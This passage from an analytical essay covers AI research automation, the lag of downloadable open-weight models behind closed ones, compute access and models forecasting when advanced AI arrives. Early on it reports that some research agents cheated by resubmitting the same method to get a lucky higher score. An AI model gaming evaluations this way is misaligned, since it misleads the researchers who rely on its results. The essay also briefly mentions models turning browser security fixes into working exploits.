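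Spending more may also improve an AI model's judgement. In TasteVal, Opus 5.0 chose experiments better when it had more time to think. A version that Jaffe and Sherburn forced to keep thinking between experiments was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard one and cost 53% more, though the margin of error includes no gain.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues started 30 runs from an idea by one of the human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that a beginner doesn't need an expert's idea to get started. But a beginner's idea is unlikely to help where an expert's did not, so the person contributes little beyond choosing the problem and paying for the runs. On problems with a quick and reliable score, compute is therefore becoming scarcer than expertise, and the laboratories have far more compute than beginners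 do.

Expertise remains scarcer where no such score exists. Newcomers with good judgement can now hand most of the coding to AI agents and test many more ideas than before, but those without it may just produce bad research faster. Of the 1,601 methods in Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' study, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The best experts in TasteVal guarded against this kind of luck from their first experiment, but a beginner could easily mistake a lucky score for a discovery.

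None of these studies tested beginners working with agents. A trial could give novices and experienced researchers the same agents and GPUs, set some problems that have a clear score and some that don't, and vary how much each person could spend. If novices did nearly as well as the experts on both kinds of problem, agents would open research to many more people. If spending predicted the results better than experience did, most of the benefit would go to the organisations that already have the most compute.

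## How much advanced AI can ordinary computers reach?

People with ordinary computers could get advanced AI by downloading it after a large company has made it, or by inventing it before any company does. Downloading has worked well so far, since models that run on one gaming graphics card have been about a year or less behind the best models. Nobody has yet built a leading model on a home computer.

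### How far behind are downloadable models?

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured the lag for models that fit in the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090. The card has 32 gigabytes, of which Epoch AI set aside about 7 for the text the model is working on and 2 for other software. At roughly half a byte per parameter, the rest holds a model with about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 tokens of text, but models that write out their reasoning can average 20,000, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

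Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the scores of the best closed models and another through those of the best models that fit the card. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
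| LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags rest partly on the same results, because the combined score includes both sets of questions. The longest lag comes from the only measure based on people's votes. Developers can train small models on material that resembles a well-known test, but it is harder to prepare them for whatever users may ask. Epoch AI therefore warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the scores suggest. However, models that fit the card were catching up in the votes, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the best closed models.

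People who can afford to buy or rent a larger machine can choose from more models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size were four months behind the best closed models. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

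The "not clearly better" standard is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with randomly resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that the best closed models have gained since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

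It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The overall lag may have grown slightly, since Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The lag seems to have shrunk in hacking and other cyber skills. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in 2026, down from a lag of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

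### Why the true lag is probably longer

Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. Their developers may be working harder to raise scores on public benchmarks, so a single public benchmark can be very misleading. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But GLM-5.3 did worse than both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, and it was more than half a year behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly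 weaker than the strongest closed American models.

The measured lag also leaves out the time between when a company finishes a model and when it releases it. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, releases it in April and sees an open-weight model match it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the company had that ability for seven months before anyone could download a model that matched it. The more companies delay releases for safety or commercial reasons, the shorter the lag will look. Axios reports that some American laboratories are slowing their releases because of security risks. Developers of open-weight models can delay releases too. In August 2026 Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, though Epoch AI counted it as an open-weight model by October.

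Even with these corrections, the models people can download are very capable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Running a model is not making one

A gaming card can run models it could never have trained. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, for example, fits easily on a top gaming card, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 3090, a gaming card many academics use, would need more than 700 years to do that much computation, even at its full rated speed of 70 trillion FLOP/s.

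Memory is another obstacle, because training stores several numbers for every parameter. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that one RTX 3090 graphics card would take about four years to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The card could not train a model with 6.9 billion parameters, though it can run one. In their survey of academics, 70–80% used GPUs for work such as running models, adapting them and training small ones. Only 17% pre-trained language models from scratch, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

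Universities appear in Epoch AI's list of leading models that run on gaming cards, but mainly for adapting existing models. Researchers mostly from universities built s1-32B from a model by Alibaba, and a Berkeley-based group built Vicuna-13B from Meta's Llama.

Home users therefore depend on large companies to keep publishing weights, and those companies can stop. Meta, whose Llama models made it one of the main suppliers of open weights, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service on its own machines, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. If the other developers followed, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would grow by a month every month.

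As long as developers keep publishing, ordinary computers could reach advanced AI without catching up with the frontier, because advanced AI is a fixed level of ability. If the lag for gaming cards stayed at a year, people could run advanced AI at home about a year after a company first built it. But this assumes that advanced AI can fit in a few tens of gigabytes, and we can't infer that from the lag measured on today's tests. Home users would also get it too late to have made it arrive sooner.

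### Falling costs help the richest too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why small users can keep gaining ability without overtaking large ones. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute. The function f_h converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better methods.

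When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Everyone benefits from the performance effect, including the organisation with the largest budget, so that organisation still reaches new abilities first.

Image recognition shows how fast the access effect can be. Training a model to correctly label 93% of the photographs in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell almost fourfold a year. If all AI training became cheaper at that pace, a hobbyist with $1,000 could train the equivalent of today's billion-dollar model in about ten and a half years. By then, a company's billion dollars would also buy a million times as much training as it does now.

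The model assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, but Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies keep some methods secret and have increased their spending much faster than others. The experiments comparing the Transformer with the older LSTM also suggest that the best published methods save far more compute in large models than in small ones. All three differences widen the gap between large companies and people using ordinary computers.

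The gap between richer and poorer developers can narrow when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task. A leading developer can also lose its advantage by publishing its model's weights, since others can then use the model without paying to train it.

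Recent language models fit the access effect. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored 147 on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Half a year later Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 and took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1/86 as much. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and Kimi's developers may have reduced the compute they needed through distillation. But training Kimi K2.5 on eight H100s would still take almost sixty years, so the reduction mainly helped other companies.

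Running models has also become much cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, so a model that reasoned at length counted as more expensive. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better methods.

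Yet the total cost of running a benchmark stayed the same or rose, because newer models were larger and generated more text before answering. For some models, a single run of one programming benchmark cost thousands of dollars. A user on a small budget could buy last year's quality for a fraction of the old price, but the best answers remained expensive.

### Could a small group get there first?

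The opposite view has a long history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, coined a "Moore's law of mad science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. He meant that building something dangerous takes less skill as hardware improves. Yudkowsky has also said that real AI would more likely come from a small group than from a large industry.

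The saying is a joke with a serious point, and nobody has measured the rate it gives. It describes the access effect, so it could be true even if a small group is never the first to develop a dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues agree that such abilities will spread, but expect them to appear first in models trained by the largest spenders.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, has argued that the program for human-level AI will probably be tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. He thinks only about half a dozen important ideas are missing, each simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope. But a short program can need enormous computers. The 630-line program that Andrej Karpathy gave his research agent trains a language model, and nearly all the information in the finished model is in its weights, which only training can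 supply. Even if Carmack is right about the program's length, we don't know how much compute it will need.

Others argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread. AI methods tend to be simple once someone has found them, and many engineers outside the leading companies could list plausible ways to give models better memory or longer-term plans. On this view, they mostly lack money and compute, and compute keeps getting cheaper. But finding out which ideas work together takes many experiments, and the leading companies can run far more of them. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect outsiders to copy advances quickly than to expect one of them to develop advanced AI first.

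In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, makes a more radical argument, in which the companies' large machines hardly matter. He believes language models will never become advanced AI. His test for advanced AI is whether it could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He thinks a different kind of learning algorithm could do this, and that the human brain proves such an algorithm exists.

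The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing. The algorithm can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is small. Yet the same brain design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack.

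Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need "something like one consumer gaming GPU", both to run and to train. He expects training to use a thousand times less compute than the language models of 2022. One of the largest of that year, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, took roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A thousandth of that would take about 14 months on an RTX 3090, or nine days and about $5,000 on eight rented H100s. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups could train such an AI once somebody published the method.

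### A brain's worth of computing for $1,300

A much older forecast helps test whether home hardware is fast enough. In 1998 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its computing power at about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

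Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 trillion bytes, one for each synapse, or connection between nerve cells. He predicted that home computers would match the brain's speed before 2030, and thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. At its 2024 price, the RTX 3090 comes close to his figures for speed and cost but not for memory.

| | Moravec's estimate for the brain | One RTX 3090 |
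|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 100 trillion | 70 trillion |
| Memory | 100 terabytes | 24 gigabytes |
| Price | about $1,000, as the target | $1,300 |

Two such cards would exceed Moravec's speed figure. Adjusted for inflation, one card cost less than his target price, though a buyer also needs the rest of the computer. Cheap hardware therefore arrived roughly when he forecast.

However, a GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large matrices of low-precision numbers, while Moravec was counting instructions on a general-purpose computer. He made this distinction himself for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 for general use. If the brain's algorithm did not suit a GPU, the card would be much slower than the table suggests.

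The difference in memory is about 4,000-fold. Moravec thought a computer needed about one megabyte for each MIPS, and that a machine with much less would seem fast but could run only small programs. Home users run into this limit with language models. A reader of Byrnes's essay used the same synapse count to object that one gaming card could not hold a human-level AI. One byte per synapse may be an overestimate, though, since language models with about a trillion parameters already store more facts than any person.

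Another reader estimated that the human brain does about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, more than a hundred times the training compute that Byrnes's guess implies. Renting that much compute would have cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, which a start-up or a university could afford. If either figure is right, small groups have access to enough compute to build human-level AI but lack the algorithm.

### What the record of large-scale training suggests

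In 1998 Moravec expected AI researchers to wait for cheap machines, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Companies have since spent far more, because they can copy a trained model as often as they like and spread the cost across millions of customers.

He did foresee the copying in the same article, where he described big computers "at the factory" that would process large training sets and pass the results to robots with modest processors. He suggested that the factory machines might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' processors. The real difference has become much larger. A machine would have to be more than 200,000 times as fast as an RTX 3090 to do the estimated training computation of Grok 4 in one year.

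All the leading models so far have come from large machines of this kind. That is good evidence about language models but weaker evidence against Byrnes's prediction that an entirely different method will work. One of his readers argued that the evidence extends to other methods. Researchers have built several alternatives to the Transformer, and some match it but none clearly beats it. The reader concluded that most progress comes from scale. Another reader replied that the alternatives might share a weakness because they all learn in much the same way. Byrnes added in July 2026 that many efficiency gains in language models come from their dependence on data and compute, so those gains reveal little about an algorithm without that dependence.

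Critics also ask why nobody has found such a powerful method already. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, so he thinks a method can be simple and still be hard to find.

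*Foom and Doom 1* may still be right that a better algorithm exists, since the brain learns from far less text than a language model does. But decades of brain research have not revealed it, as Byrnes acknowledges, and nobody has shown that it would run well on a gaming graphics card. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes a related assumption in Yudkowsky's scenario, that an AI slightly smarter than people could quickly make enormous improvements to itself on normal hardware.

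Even if a small group found the algorithm, it might not be the first to build advanced AI with it. Companies could copy a published method and run it on hundreds of thousands of chips, much as Google quickly bought the start-up formed by AlexNet's inventors. The small group would have its best chance if advanced AI came very soon after the first impressive results. Byrnes expects this to take at most about two years and no more than 30 person-years of research, and thinks it could happen within a single training run. If the last steps took thousands of experiments, as they have for language models, the companies would have time to overtake the inventors.

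## How does wider access enter forecasts of when advanced AI arrives?

Models for forecasting advanced AI use the amount of compute in the largest training runs and, in newer models, the number of AI researchers. They almost never include the number of people who own computers, so wider access changes such a forecast only if it changes the amount of compute in those runs or the number of researchers.

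### What forecasters count

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, listed more hardware and more scientists among the things that could bring advanced AI sooner. They expected countries such as China and India to add many researchers, and noted that cheap computing could enlarge the field by expanding the whole computer industry. This is close to the argument about cheap computing, but their list doesn't show how much sooner advanced AI would arrive.

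In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought openness would more likely speed up AI than slow it down. If developers publish their code and methods, other people can build on them without repeating the work. But companies may also spend less on research if competitors can use the results at once. Wider access to knowledge matters even if the number of researchers stays the same, because they achieve more when they can all see the same results.

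In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The date then depended on the price of compute, how much someone would be willing to pay for a single training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The median was around 2050. Falling prices bring the date closer in this forecast because the biggest spender can buy more compute. The number of other people who can afford a GPU has no effect, because Cotra assumed a rate of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on how many people work on algorithms.

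Tom Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, calculates that rate instead of assuming it. In the model, research spending improves software and chips, with diminishing returns, and AI systems gradually take over research tasks. With Davidson's original settings, advanced AI arrived in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data move the result to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Adding researchers brings advanced AI sooner in this model, but dividing the same chips among more people delays it. This is because the model calculates the size of the largest training run by multiplying the world's AI compute by the share that goes into that run, and dividing the chips lowers that share.

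The AI Futures Model, which a group of forecasters released in December 2025, follows one leading AI company. Its inputs include the company's researchers, experimental compute and training compute. It first estimates when AI will be able to do all of the company's coding, then when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing experiments. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, one of its makers put the median date for fully automated coding in mid-2032 and another put it in 2030.

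The forecasters' previous model gave January 2027 for a similar milestone, and their new one gave December 2031. About one year of the delay came from adding experimental compute as an input, and about another came from expecting the leading company's compute and staff to grow more slowly. The model doesn't count people with home computers unless the company hires them.

A much simpler model gives a similar date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, assuming compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

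### An equation for software progress

Most recent models calculate software progress with some version of this equation:

g = cR^λA^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and g is its yearly growth rate. Forecasters usually measure A by efficiency, so A doubles when a model needs half as much compute to reach the same ability. R is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall speed.

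The exponent λ is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate more of one another's work. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by only 1.41. AI systems doing research could have the same problem. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on working in parallel could delay very rapid progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

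The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, the same research effort produces growth only half as fast once software is ten times better, so steady progress requires more and more research.

λ and β are hard to measure separately, as Tadepalli explains, but their ratio is easier to measure. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research. At a ratio of 1, software doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

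Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 1.07 for AI, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The paper also lists earlier estimates, including 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, and warns that the number of researchers in a field may be a poor measure of research effort.

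Cunningham and colleagues have collected estimates of how fast the inputs and outputs are growing.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4 to 5 times |
| World's AI chips, by computing power | 3.3 times |
| Staff at frontier laboratories | 2 to 3 times |
| Efficiency of pre-training | 3 times |
| Efficiency of all stages of training together | 3.5 or 10 times, depending on the study |

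The last row matters most for judging the value of extra researchers but is also the least certain. Few companies have published their training compute since 2024, so outsiders cannot calculate precisely how much these companies' methods have improved.

### What would a fifth more researchers change?

Suppose that training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 6 times, which is within the range of the estimates. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 30 times a year. Suppose also that advanced AI needs a million times today's effective compute. Nobody knows the real figure, but with this one the wait is

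ln(1,000,000) / (ln 5 + ln 6) = 13.8 / (1.61 + 1.79) = 4.1 years

If the number of researchers rises by a fifth, the new ones are as skilled and as well equipped as the existing ones, and λ = 0.5, the growth rate of software rises by a factor of 1.2^0.5, or about 1.095, from 1.79 to 1.96. The wait falls to 13.8 / (1.61 + 1.96), or 3.9 years, so advanced AI arrives 71 days sooner.

This calculation omits β, so it doesn't account for the additional researchers using up the easier ideas sooner. If research effort is already tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, including β cuts the gain from 71 days to 28.

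The gain is small because research effort that triples every year grows by a fifth in two months even without the newcomers. They can therefore put software research at most two months ahead. Software supplies about half of the growth in effective compute, so AI as a whole gets at most about one month ahead. This limit holds whether advanced AI needs a million or a trillion times today's effective compute, and for any value of λ.

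Extra researchers would make a much bigger difference if research effort stopped growing so quickly. If it grew by only 20% a year, adding 20% more researchers would eventually put software research a year ahead.

### If the newcomers have no compute

Wider access to cheap computers adds researchers but not data-centre GPUs. If salaries are a third of research costs, Cunningham and colleagues' rule about spending shares implies that 20% more researchers with no additional compute for experiments would raise research effort by about 6%. Advanced AI would then arrive 10 days sooner, compared with 28 days sooner if research effort rose by the full 20%.

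Even this could be an overestimate. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the time it takes to run experiments was the main constraint on speeding up progress. If researchers could not substitute for compute at all, the gain would be zero.

The table compares several cases, all with λ = 0.5. The third row assumes that each newcomer works at home and achieves a tenth as much as an existing researcher. The one-tenth figure is invented.

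| Researchers added | Days sooner, ignoring β | Days sooner, including β |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth more, fully equipped | 71 | 28 |
| A fifth more, with no additional compute | 24 | 10 |
| A fifth more, each achieving a tenth as much | 8 | 3 |
| 10,000 fully equipped, added to 200,000 | 19 | 8 |

The last row uses the earlier invented example, in which a billion more people get computers and 10,000 of them become AI researchers. The starting number is 200,000 researchers, because Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people already do some form of AI software research. On these assumptions, advanced AI arrives about one to three weeks sooner if someone also supplies the 10,000 new researchers with good hardware, and less than a week sooner if they bring no additional compute.

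Forethought points out that the vast majority of existing researchers are not trying to improve the most capable models. If the newcomers brought in by wider access were unusually likely to do so, they would have a disproportionately large effect on progress.

The equation also treats research as a steady flow, but a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. In the same example, doubling training efficiency saves 74 days. Moonshot reported a gain of that size for Muon, which Keller Jordan's group developed on one machine. If Muon improves efficiency by only 10%, as a test on somewhat larger models suggested, it saves 10 days. The Transformer's estimated 352-fold gain would save 1.7 years.

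By this measure, one good idea from a small group could have a larger effect than thousands of newcomers would on average, but only if the laboratories would not soon have found the idea themselves.

### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers have also estimated the value of these inputs. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers to imagine the previous decade with less of one input. Each question received between 59 and 71 answers. The group repeated the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents, though each saw only some of the questions.

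| Imagined change over the decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 survey | Median loss of progress, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many researchers, of the same quality | 30% | 25% |
| Computing became 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 50% | 60% |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

In both years, respondents expected losing researchers to do the least harm. They expected slower falls in the price of computing to do about twice as much harm. The comparison is not exact, because in the price question computing ended the decade four times as expensive as it really was, while the other questions only halved an input.

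The hardware question comes closest to the argument about cheap computing because it concerns price, but the answers mix two effects. More expensive computers would have kept some people out of the field and left everyone else with less compute. The much smaller loss from halving the number of researchers suggests that respondents were thinking mostly of the reduction in compute.

On a simple reading, the answers about researchers fit the value of λ in the worked case. If progress is proportional to R^λ, a 30% loss of progress when R halves implies a λ of about 0.5, and a 25% loss implies about 0.4. But if half of all progress came from compute and would have continued regardless, software progress must have fallen by 60% or 50% to produce those losses, which implies a λ of 1 or higher. The respondents were also guessing about a hypothetical decade, so their answers are better evidence of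 what the field believed than of what would have happened.

### Users, investors and recruits

Wider access to computing could matter more because of the money users spend than because of the research they do. Video game players, for example, paid for much of the early development of GPUs without needing to know anything about AI. Their spending enters Cotra's forecast as a fall in the price of compute.

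Chatbot users now play a similar part. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models better. They think this is already happening at AI companies, whose revenue has been growing about threefold a year. People need only a phone to take part, so the loop includes most of those whose devices are useless for programming.

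Additional users also bring in money that laboratories can spend on researchers and compute together. If this lets them spend a fifth more on researchers, experimental compute and training compute, and prices stay the same, advanced AI arrives 48 days sooner in the worked case. A fifth more researchers without more compute brought it forward by only 10 days.

A large increase in the number of users could produce little revenue. The people who have yet to come online are mostly poor, and many would use a free service. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which people valued AI chatbots at far more than the companies earned from them. They note that outside investors, rather than customers, finance most of the laboratories' spending. New users would then matter mainly by persuading investors that the market will keep growing. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so some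 of the additional money would push up prices instead of buying more compute.

A larger pool of programmers could also help the laboratories hire. The laboratories' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year, which can't continue for long unless they find enough suitable people. The AI Futures Model lists recruitment as one of the limits that could slow AI progress, along with chip production, investment and energy. Someone who learned on a cheap computer and then joins a laboratory can use its hardware, so a lack of compute no longer holds them back.

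No model described here links the number of people who can program to the number the laboratories hire. A forecaster could add this link by estimating how quickly a laboratory's hiring slows, or how much its wages rise, when there are fewer qualified applicants. A larger pool would change little if the laboratories already reject many people who could do the work, but it could keep research growing for longer if they leave posts empty. In the worked case, this continued growth matters more than a single increase in numbers.

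### Could concentration be faster?

The same models also give reasons to think that progress would be faster if fewer organisations did the work. One is that concentrating chips allows a larger training run. If the leading company gave up half its training compute to other people, the worked case would take 74 days longer, unless those people's discoveries made up for the delay. Giving up a tenth would add 11 days. Some published methods also yield larger gains on large machines, as tests of the Transformer against the older LSTM suggested.

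A single organisation can also stop its teams from running the same experiment twice, while separate groups can avoid this duplication only if they publish what they try, including what fails. In the equation, better coordination has the same effect as a higher λ.

But this argument supports sharing results as much as concentrating the work. Several large companies that keep secrets from one another may duplicate more work than scattered researchers who publish, so the openness Bostrom discusses could bring some of the benefits of concentration without putting everyone in one company. Concentration would also slow progress if the people in charge overlooked a good idea that outsiders would have tried. The equation leaves out that loss because R adds up research effort without regard to how varied it is.

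Concentrating training compute and concentrating researchers are separate choices. The forecasting models give a fairly clear reason to expect a larger training run to bring advanced AI sooner, but almost no evidence about whether 1,000 researchers do better in one laboratory or spread across a hundred. This is because the models either add up all the researchers or count only those at the leading company.

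### Would today's newcomers arrive in time?

A 12-year-old who gets a first computer in 2026 and later earns a doctorate might finish it in about 2041. One who skips university and joins a laboratory at 20 would start in 2034. Both dates fall after METR's median forecast for automating almost all AI research. If that forecast is right, giving children computers now will hardly affect when advanced AI arrives, however talented the children are. Most of the people who could still affect that date can already program.

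Forecasts of a later arrival leave more time for wider access to have an effect. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The children of 2026 would have time to contribute before then, but AI systems would already be doing more of the research by the time these children were ready.

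These forecasts are also too uncertain to reveal an effect of a few weeks. Grace and colleagues obtained a date 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. The date for a 50% chance also moved from 2047 to 2116 when they asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, although the two questions describe almost the same thing.
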